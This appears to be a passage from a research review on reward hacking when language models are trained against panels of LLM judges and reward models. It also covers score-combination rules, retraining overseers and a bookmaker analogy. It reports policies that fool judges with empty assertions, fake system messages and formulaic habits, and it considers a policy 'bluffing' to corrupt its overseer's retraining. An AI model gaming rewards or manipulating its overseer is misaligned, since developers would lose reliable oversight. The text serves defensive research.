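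When all nine judges agreed on the sentence questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the panel to reason step by step made its errors more correlated. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

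Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since Kohli found that each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer models. The table gives its results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
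|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five weaker models to the six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes, because weak and strong models tended to fail on different questions. But a majority vote of three strong models was more accurate than a majority vote of all eleven. Wrong benchmark labels may account for some of the correlation among the strong models. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is scored as making the same mistake, and judges that are 92% accurate make few other mistakes.

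Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. A bookmaker has a similar problem if it checks its odds against those of ten rivals that all copy one firm, because the rivals' agreement is no better evidence than that firm's odds alone.

Effective votes measure how noisy an average is, but not how much the judges' blind spots overlap. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad outputs, and any two of them both accept 5%. If all three share the same 5%, both a unanimous vote and a majority vote accept 5%. If each pair shares a different 5%, a unanimous vote accepts none and a majority vote accepts 15%. The error correlation is 0.44 in both cases. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. When they applied their selection method to eight sets of factual claims, it chose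 a plain majority vote every time.

### Ways to combine the scores

A developer needs to put judges' numerical scores on a common scale before combining them. A judge whose scores range from 0 to 1 has far more influence on an average than one whose scores range from 0.7 to 0.8. Reward models' scores also need a correction for each prompt. Otherwise, one model may score every answer lower than the others do, and its score will always be the one used when the developer takes the minimum.

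The simplest rule is to average the scores, but one badly mistaken judge can then decide the result. Suppose two judges each give a good answer 0.7 but give an exploit 1.0 and 0.5. The exploit ranks higher by average score, at 0.75, but lower if the rule takes the minimum. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a property of the combined score, not of any one component. A developer therefore has to test the judges and the rule together.

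Using the minimum score, or requiring a unanimous verdict, lets any one judge block an exploit. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the judges' disagreement from their average score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls the principle that an output should earn less when the reward model is uncertain about it "pessimism". In this invented example, the rule subtracts one standard deviation of the judges' scores.

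| Output | Average score | Disagreement | Score after discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Exploit that fools some judges | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Exploit that fools every judge | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The discount puts both the first exploit and the excellent answer below the ordinary good answer. It barely affects the exploit that fools every judge.

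This discount is the closest thing an overseer has to a dealer's spread, though the comparison is an inference. Both make an offer less generous to allow for possible mistakes. Unlike a spread, the discount varies between outputs, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. A dealer widens its spread when more of its customers are informed, but the discount almost disappears when the judges all make the same mistake, which is when it is most needed.

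Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why more judges wouldn't help. In one version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u of its own. With k judges,

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k
- average disagreement, measured as variance = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

Adding judges reduces only the part of the average error that the judges don't share, and the shared part doesn't affect how much they disagree. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the outputs really were that much better. Comparing the scores with those of a single reference judge helps only partly, since random errors in the reference look like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest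 using two references of different types, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

Strict rules also reject more good outputs. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, a panel that must accept unanimously rejects 27% with three judges and 61% with nine. Under GRPO, rejecting more outputs increases the training weight of each accepted one. Lowering the acceptance rate from 40% to 20% raises that weight from 1.15 to 1.87, by the earlier formula for groups of eight. An exploit that every judge accepts could therefore spread faster under a strict panel than under a single lenient judge.

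### Early results with reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" model supplied the preferences used to train five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

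When selecting the best of up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, or about 75% with the reversed preferences. With those preferences, averaging the five scores still eventually led to a fall in the gold score, but using the minimum or subtracting a multiple of the variance didn't.

In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. The experiment was a favourable test for ensembles because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results. The label errors were all random, so the reward models had no systematic mistake to learn.

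Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time.

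For summaries, the largest of these reward models selected the best of several outputs, and a still larger reward model compared the winner with the starting policy's output. The winner scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected it, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs.

In reinforcement learning, some exploits received high scores from all five members of an ensemble. About half of the outputs from a policy trained to be helpful contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles express uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimate their uncertainty far from their training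 data. Optimization can move the policy's outputs so far from that data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. If the members' errors average out to zero, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that the true reward would produce, but if the members share a bias, it leads just as reliably to the policy for the biased reward.

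### Panels of LLM judges in training

Most of the recent work on correlated judges concerns evaluation. Gupta and Joshi review two methods for combining judges, one of them the weighted votes in Kohli's study, and note that neither had been tested inside reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues used their unanimous panel only to measure exploitation. But three other studies trained policies against several LLM judges, with mixed results.

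In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions. With a single judge, the policy scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges gave 0.307, which was worse than using the better of the two alone.

They then had training ignore the roughly 5% of outputs on which the two judges' ratings were far apart. They replaced each such output's reward with the average of the rest of its group, which made its training weight zero. This is the overseer's equivalent of a dealer refusing to trade. It raised the score to 0.347, a small gain over the best single judge, and the researchers had tried several thresholds for disagreement.

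Their best method also gave more weight to the more confident judge and scored 0.364. But GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges and also graded the test, so part of the improvement may reflect its own mistakes. On science questions, where the test had fixed answers, the best method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Ignoring disagreement also can't remove a preference that the judges share. After training against each of four judges, the average answer length had risen from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742.

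*EvoLM* (2026) compared five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging and majority voting. Policies trained with the combined judges scored 66.2% to 67.7%, while a policy trained with only one of the judges scored 69.3%. This is probably because the judges used their scales differently, so combining their ratings blurred the distinction between good and bad outputs.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the clearest failure in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and asked an evaluator whether each answer was correct, without showing it the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would answer yes. When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. In longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because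 the model had learned to assert that its answers were the only logical conclusion.

They then averaged the log-probabilities from four different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again, and the policy returned to empty assertions that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though averaging logarithms is fairly strict, because one very low score greatly reduces the reward. If three evaluators assign a 99% probability to an answer being correct and the fourth assigns 1%, the combined probability is 31%, compared with about 75% for an ordinary average.

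### What makes a second overseer useful?

A second overseer can be more useful than a more accurate one if it shares fewer of the first overseer's mistakes. Suppose the first overseer accepts 10 of every 100 bad outputs. A stronger judge accepts only 8, but 7 of them are among those 10, so requiring both to approve lets 7 through. A cruder check accepts 30, but only 1 is among the 10, so pairing it with the first overseer lets just 1 through. The cruder check is the better choice as long as it doesn't reject too many good outputs.

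Changing the random seed produces little of this kind of difference. When Hossain and colleagues added a copy of a judge trained with a different seed, their panel gained only 0.11 effective votes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, separate pretraining helped more but did not prevent the shared exploits. The correlations among the strongest models show that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee this kind of difference either.

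Training an overseer on different data can make it much less vulnerable to particular exploits. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, a small judge fine-tuned to check answers accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems. If this judge were on a panel whose members all had to accept an answer, a pattern that made up 2% of a policy's outputs would earn at most 0.02 false rewards per step, far below 1.92, the lowest rate at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. But Lyu and colleagues trained each policy against only one judge, so they didn't test whether a policy would find another exploit that the whole panel accepts.

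Giving an overseer different evidence can work better than adding more models. Rentschler and Roberts went back to using the model as its own evaluator, but showed it the right answer on some problems. With 10% of the answers visible, accuracy remained stable in long training runs, and with only 1% it fell slightly. So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "yes". Persuading the evaluator to raise that probability from 90% to 99% gains the policy about 0.1. If an evaluator that can see the right answer puts the probability at 0.01%, the policy loses about 9, so one such problem in a hundred cancels most of the gain from the others.

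A different type of check can help for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded a policy's own majority answer, as in the earlier run where reward accuracy fell. This experiment also required a proof of that answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The policy averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained on the true answers. Confident wording doesn't affect Lean's checks, so Lean is unlikely to share a language model's tendency to accept empty assertions. But it can still accept a proof of a formal statement that misrepresents the original problem.

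## Does retraining the overseer work as moving the line does?

Limits on optimization and panels of judges leave each overseer's own mistakes in place. A bookmaker that discovers a mistake changes the odds, and a developer can try to do the same by retraining the overseer on bad outputs that it has accepted. The loop has four steps:

1. Collect outputs that the overseer has accepted from the current policy.
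2. Label a sample of them with a reference check.
3. Update the overseer using the new labels.
4. Continue training the policy against the updated overseer, then start again.

How often to repeat the loop depends on how fast exploits grow. In the earlier example, a pattern earns about three false rewards per step. If the judge accepts 21% of the 256 outputs in each step, the pattern makes up about 3 of the 54 accepted outputs. If the developer labels five accepted outputs at every step, there is a 95% chance that the pattern will appear at least once in the 50 labels from the first ten steps. The trend that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs puts the start of exploitation at about step 90. Repeating the loop every ten or twenty steps would therefore leave time to react, as long as the reviewers recognize one odd answer as a trick that could spread.

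The developer also has to choose which outputs to label. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used true labels for 20% of the problems and the policy's own majority answers as labels for the rest. Training collapsed when the researchers chose the 20% at random, but not when they targeted specific problems.

Finally, the developer has to decide whether to keep old cases in the training data. An overseer that learns only from the latest exploits may forget earlier ones, and the policy could then return to them. Keeping old cases takes little extra work because they need no new labels.

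### What happens after a patch

To test the effect of a perfect patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs with a fixed rule that rejected one of the 14 patterns from the first step and left the judge's other verdicts unchanged. An exploit still took hold in all four runs.

In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had won the original run. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the original winner won again. Fixing the judge's worst measured weakness did not change which exploit came first, much as a bookmaker saves nothing by correcting odds that nobody is betting on.

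The short delays fit the trend from the main runs. If the leading pattern earns four false rewards per step and the next earns three, exploitation should begin at about step 70 without a patch and step 90 with one. The patch would help far more if the next pattern earned only one false reward per step, which was too few for any pattern to take hold in the main runs. A developer may therefore see little benefit from the first few patches and a large benefit from the last.

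Ranking patterns by exposure is not enough to predict the next exploit. In one run, after the rule blocked the winning pattern, the fake system message had the highest exposure of those left. But the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all of the policy's outputs, so GRPO gave it almost no advantage. The pattern that became common instead ranked third in exposure.

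A learned patch is less precise than a rule. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The scores it gave the policy rose throughout training, but the policy's results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose and then fell.

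A language model had identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply had none of these habits and the other had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and retrained the reward model. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%, so what had changed could not be seen from test accuracy.

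The new habits may have been the next-best exploits already available, like the replacement patterns in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Retraining may also have created new mistakes, because it can change a neural network's judgement of every output, whereas a bookmaker can change the odds on one match alone. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also tested only one round of retraining. The preferred replies all came from the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, so the new pairs taught the model to avoid certain habits but contained little new information about what makes a reply good.

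Gupta and Joshi report a more encouraging result from *AdvJudge-Zero*, a study of judges that give yes/no verdicts. They fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, which suggests that much of the improvement came from runs that would otherwise have had very many false positives. Across two datasets, the fine-tuned judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

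A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. These weaknesses didn't cause another collapse, but the study used only one pairing of policy and judge, and a different policy might find them more easily. The patch may have worked better than Baldo and colleagues' because the target was simpler. With the original judge, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which are easier to define as wrong than a slightly formulaic reply to a patient.

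### Which mistakes to correct first

Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of errors. Their small network had learned two kinds of wrong answer to multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted both. One kind was a single answer shared by every problem, and the other was a different answer for each problem. One patch removed the shared answer, and the other removed all the individual ones.

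With small training steps, the policy reached 98.7% accuracy with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. With steps three times as large, the gap averaged 38 percentage points, and the first patch was better in nine of ten runs. The verifier's average reward was at least 0.973 in every condition, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

Some of the gap does not come from shared parameters. When each problem had its own parameters, the first patch was still about 6 points better, because the policy initially gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. That accounts for most of the 8-point gap with cautious steps, but only about 6 of the 38 points with larger ones. The researchers planted all the errors in a tiny model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models, but the priority of correcting shared errors first probably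 does. Similarly, a bookmaker that overrates home teams in every match should correct that before an equal number of unrelated errors.

Counting the errors a patch removes can also exaggerate its value. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's programming experiment, checking 16 outputs per task was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives. But training against the original tests had barely reduced accuracy, so the repairs could recover almost nothing.

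### Correcting the overseer during training

Baldo and colleagues' main method leaves the reward model alone and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and proposes at most one new penalty, for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every output against the list. The reward is

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

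A penalty stays on the list until a batch contains no output that triggers it. The researchers tested the method on counselling and short stories, using a separate benchmark with a different scale for each.

| Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
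| Stories, with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties prevented the late decline and also improved the best scores. By the end of story training with the reward model alone, almost every story contained the same word about space, whatever the prompt. In counselling, the penalties helped most on the part of the benchmark that marks down formulaic language, where scores rose by an average of 1.14 points late in training. Scores on the other four parts rose by between 0.19 and 0.35 points. This suggests that the method mainly removed repetitive language, with a smaller benefit for clinical quality.

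This method is unlikely to catch a habit until it becomes fairly common. The language model sees two outputs from each of 16 groups and must find the habit in at least two groups. If every output is equally likely to show the habit, one that appears in 1% of outputs meets that condition about 4% of the time, and one that appears in 5% meets it about 47% of the time. The method can also drop a penalty too soon. A habit that appears in one output per thousand is absent from about 60% of batches of 512, so its penalty would soon disappear and the habit could grow back until the language model detected it again.

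Moving the line changes the odds on the next bet, but after the overseer is retrained, a policy keeps an old habit until training removes it. In the counselling run, the most common habits became much rarer after the penalties began but never disappeared.

Another approach is to replace a faulty overseer with a trusted check at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues did this with their arithmetic policies. When the faulty checker had only stopped the policy from improving, a trusted check every ten steps was enough for it to improve again, though more slowly. Preventing a complete collapse took a trusted check every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the words that fooled the faulty checker.

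The difference probably comes from what the policy learns between trusted checks. When the faulty checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly all outputs then got the same reward, so the policy learned little from the faulty steps and the trusted steps could still improve it. In the runs that collapsed, the policy learned to make up answers from the faulty steps. Once every answer in a group is wrong, a trusted check rejects them all and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so the check has to come before that point. The words that fooled the faulty checker can survive because a correct answer that contains them passes both checkers.

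Having human experts check half of all training steps would be very expensive. It would also waste their judgement, since each trusted verdict would affect only one update. Retraining the overseer on the same verdicts could improve all its later decisions.

*Cooper* (2025) also updated the policy and the reward model together, on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while training rewards jumped to nearly 1. With joint updates, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. Joint training prevented the collapse, but the final accuracy was hardly better than the fixed-model run had reached beforehand, so stopping that run before the collapse would have captured most of the benefit. A reward based on fixed rules also led to steady improvement, so reliable labels were easy to get for this task.

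In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to search for weaknesses in a fixed reward model. A second model, the auditor, learns to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others, which could reduce the number of labels a developer needs for each new exploit. Exploitation transferred too, since a policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without direct reward for sycophancy.

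Updating an overseer isn't enough if the updates contain no outside information. Gupta and Joshi describe training that rewarded a policy for its own confidence. The policy exploited a fixed version of the confidence score near step 100, while a version that changed with the policy lasted the full 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, such rewards also collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that joint training still needs human preference data from outside the system, and warns that the policy and the overseer may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

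### When customers bluff

A bookmaker that learns from bets also has to guard against bluffing. In *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors*, Birge, Feng and colleagues analyze an informed customer who places some losing bets to keep a line wrong.

Suppose a bookmaker knows that a favourite's median winning margin is either 3 or 10 points, but not which. The line is at 3 and the true median is 10, so the favourite has a 70% chance of beating the line. Ordinary customers bet according to their own unbiased estimates, so the bookmaker expects 70% of bets to be on the favourite if the median is 10, and 50% if it is 3. By Bayes' rule, each bet on the favourite multiplies the odds that the median is 10 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each bet on the underdog multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. One bet on each side multiplies them by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so evenly split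 betting makes the bookmaker more confident in the wrong line.

An informed customer can exploit this by placing 60 bets on the favourite and 40 on the underdog. At the usual terms of $110 to win $100, each bet on the favourite gains $37 on average and each bet on the underdog loses $47, so the customer expects to make 60 × 37 − 40 × 47 = $340. The bets also multiply the odds on the correct median by 1.4⁶⁰ × 0.6⁴⁰, or about 0.78. The bookmaker is now slightly more confident in the wrong line, and the customer can do the same again.

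Birge and colleagues prove that if the commission is small enough, a bookmaker who uses Bayes' rule and ignores bluffing has losses that grow in proportion to the number of bets. They measure losses against a bookmaker who knows the true median. The condition on the commission matters because the usual American margin would make this bluff unprofitable if the favourite had only a 60% chance of beating the line.

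The proof also assumes that the informed customer knows the true median, has unlimited money and can place any number of anonymous bets before anyone else. It further assumes that there are only two possible medians, that all bets are the same size, and that the bookmaker commits in advance to a rule the customer knows. Birge and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. If the customer can place only a fixed number of bets, that number limits the growth of the bookmaker's losses. If ordinary customers bet before him often enough, the bookmaker can safely ignore bluffing. In the example, once ordinary customers place more than about 51% of the bets, the informed customer can keep the line wrong only by betting on the underdog more often than on the favourite, which would lose him money even without a commission.

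The proposed solution, an "inertial" rule, counts the bets on each side and gives each bet equal weight. The 60 bets on the favourite and 40 on the underdog now move the count by 20 in the right direction. To keep the line wrong, the customer would have to place at least half his bets on the losing side, which is unprofitable.

The line must also respond slowly to the count. If bets on the correct side lead by z, the rule leaves the line slightly short of the corresponding median. The gap, measured as a probability, is

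ρ(z) = 1/(r₀ + rz)

where r₀ is fixed by the two possible medians and r controls how quickly the gap closes. With a sufficiently small r, the informed customer never bluffs. He bets honestly when the line is wrong enough to cover the commission and otherwise stays out.

The same formula shows how fast losses grow. At a gap of ρ, ordinary customers choose the correct side with probability ½ + ρ, so the lead z grows by an average of 2ρ per bet. Since ρ is roughly proportional to 1/z, the lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of bets, t. The bookmaker's loss per bet is proportional to ρ², so it falls like 1/t, and the total loss grows with the logarithm of t.

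| Bookmaker's rule | Total loss with no informed customer | Total loss with an informed customer and a small commission |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, ignoring bluffs | Stops growing | Grows in proportion to the number of bets |
| Inertial rule | Grows logarithmically | Grows logarithmically |

Going from a thousand bets to a million multiplies a linear loss by 1,000 but only doubles a logarithmic one. This protection slows learning when nobody is bluffing. Birge and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other version of the inertial rule can completely stop losses from growing. Chicago Booth's *How Bookies Can Outwit Smart Bettors* suggests the findings could also apply to financial markets such as options, where dealers similarly learn from trades.

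### Would a policy bluff?

Ordinary training does not reward a policy for bluffing. A bluffing customer accepts a loss now to make a larger profit later. In GRPO, each output's Ψ depends only on its own reward and those of the other outputs in its group, so an output gets no credit for later rewards. An output that the overseer rejects becomes less likely, even if it would have led the developer to retrain the overseer badly.

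The result on linear losses could therefore apply only to a policy that plans across updates and accepts lower rewards now for a weaker overseer later. Training would discourage that behaviour while the rewards were lower. Without evidence of such planning, a developer has no reason to retrain more slowly to prevent bluffing, although small updates may still be sensible if some labels are wrong.

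A reference check also makes bluffing much less effective. A bookmaker treats bets as evidence about the result. In the retraining loop, the policy's outputs affect which cases the developer labels, but the labels come from a source other than the policy. This protection disappears if the overseer learns from the policy's unlabelled outputs, for instance by treating the majority answer as correct.

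A policy can still spoil the overseer's training data without planning to, by filling it with outputs from the reward model's blind spots, as in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis. Honest labels may not solve this if they only compare outputs with each other. If both outputs in every pair use the same exploit, a reward model can learn which one is better but not that both are bad. Including good outputs from earlier policies in the comparisons would help, which is another reason to keep old cases.

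### The cost of finding out

A bookmaker learns the result of every match for free, even if nobody bet on it, and one result settles all the bets on that match. A developer usually has to pay for each label. Each of Baldo and colleagues' runs produced up to 102,400 outputs (200 steps of 512). At five minutes per output, an expert would need more than 8,500 hours to label them all. A 1% sample would take about 85 hours, which is feasible, but its 1,024 labels are far fewer than the 15,000 pairs used in the retraining experiment.

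Labels cover more outputs when the developer uses them to describe a kind of mistake. One written penalty can apply to every later output, as a match result applies to every bet on the match. In Baldo and colleagues' method, language models both wrote and applied the penalties, so nobody had to label individual outputs. But this works only for mistakes that the language model already classifies as undesirable.

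The cost also depends heavily on the task. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated system that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. Counselling has no such inexpensive check, and expert labels may not settle whether a reply is good. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about the quality of language models' replies, even with the same scoring guide.
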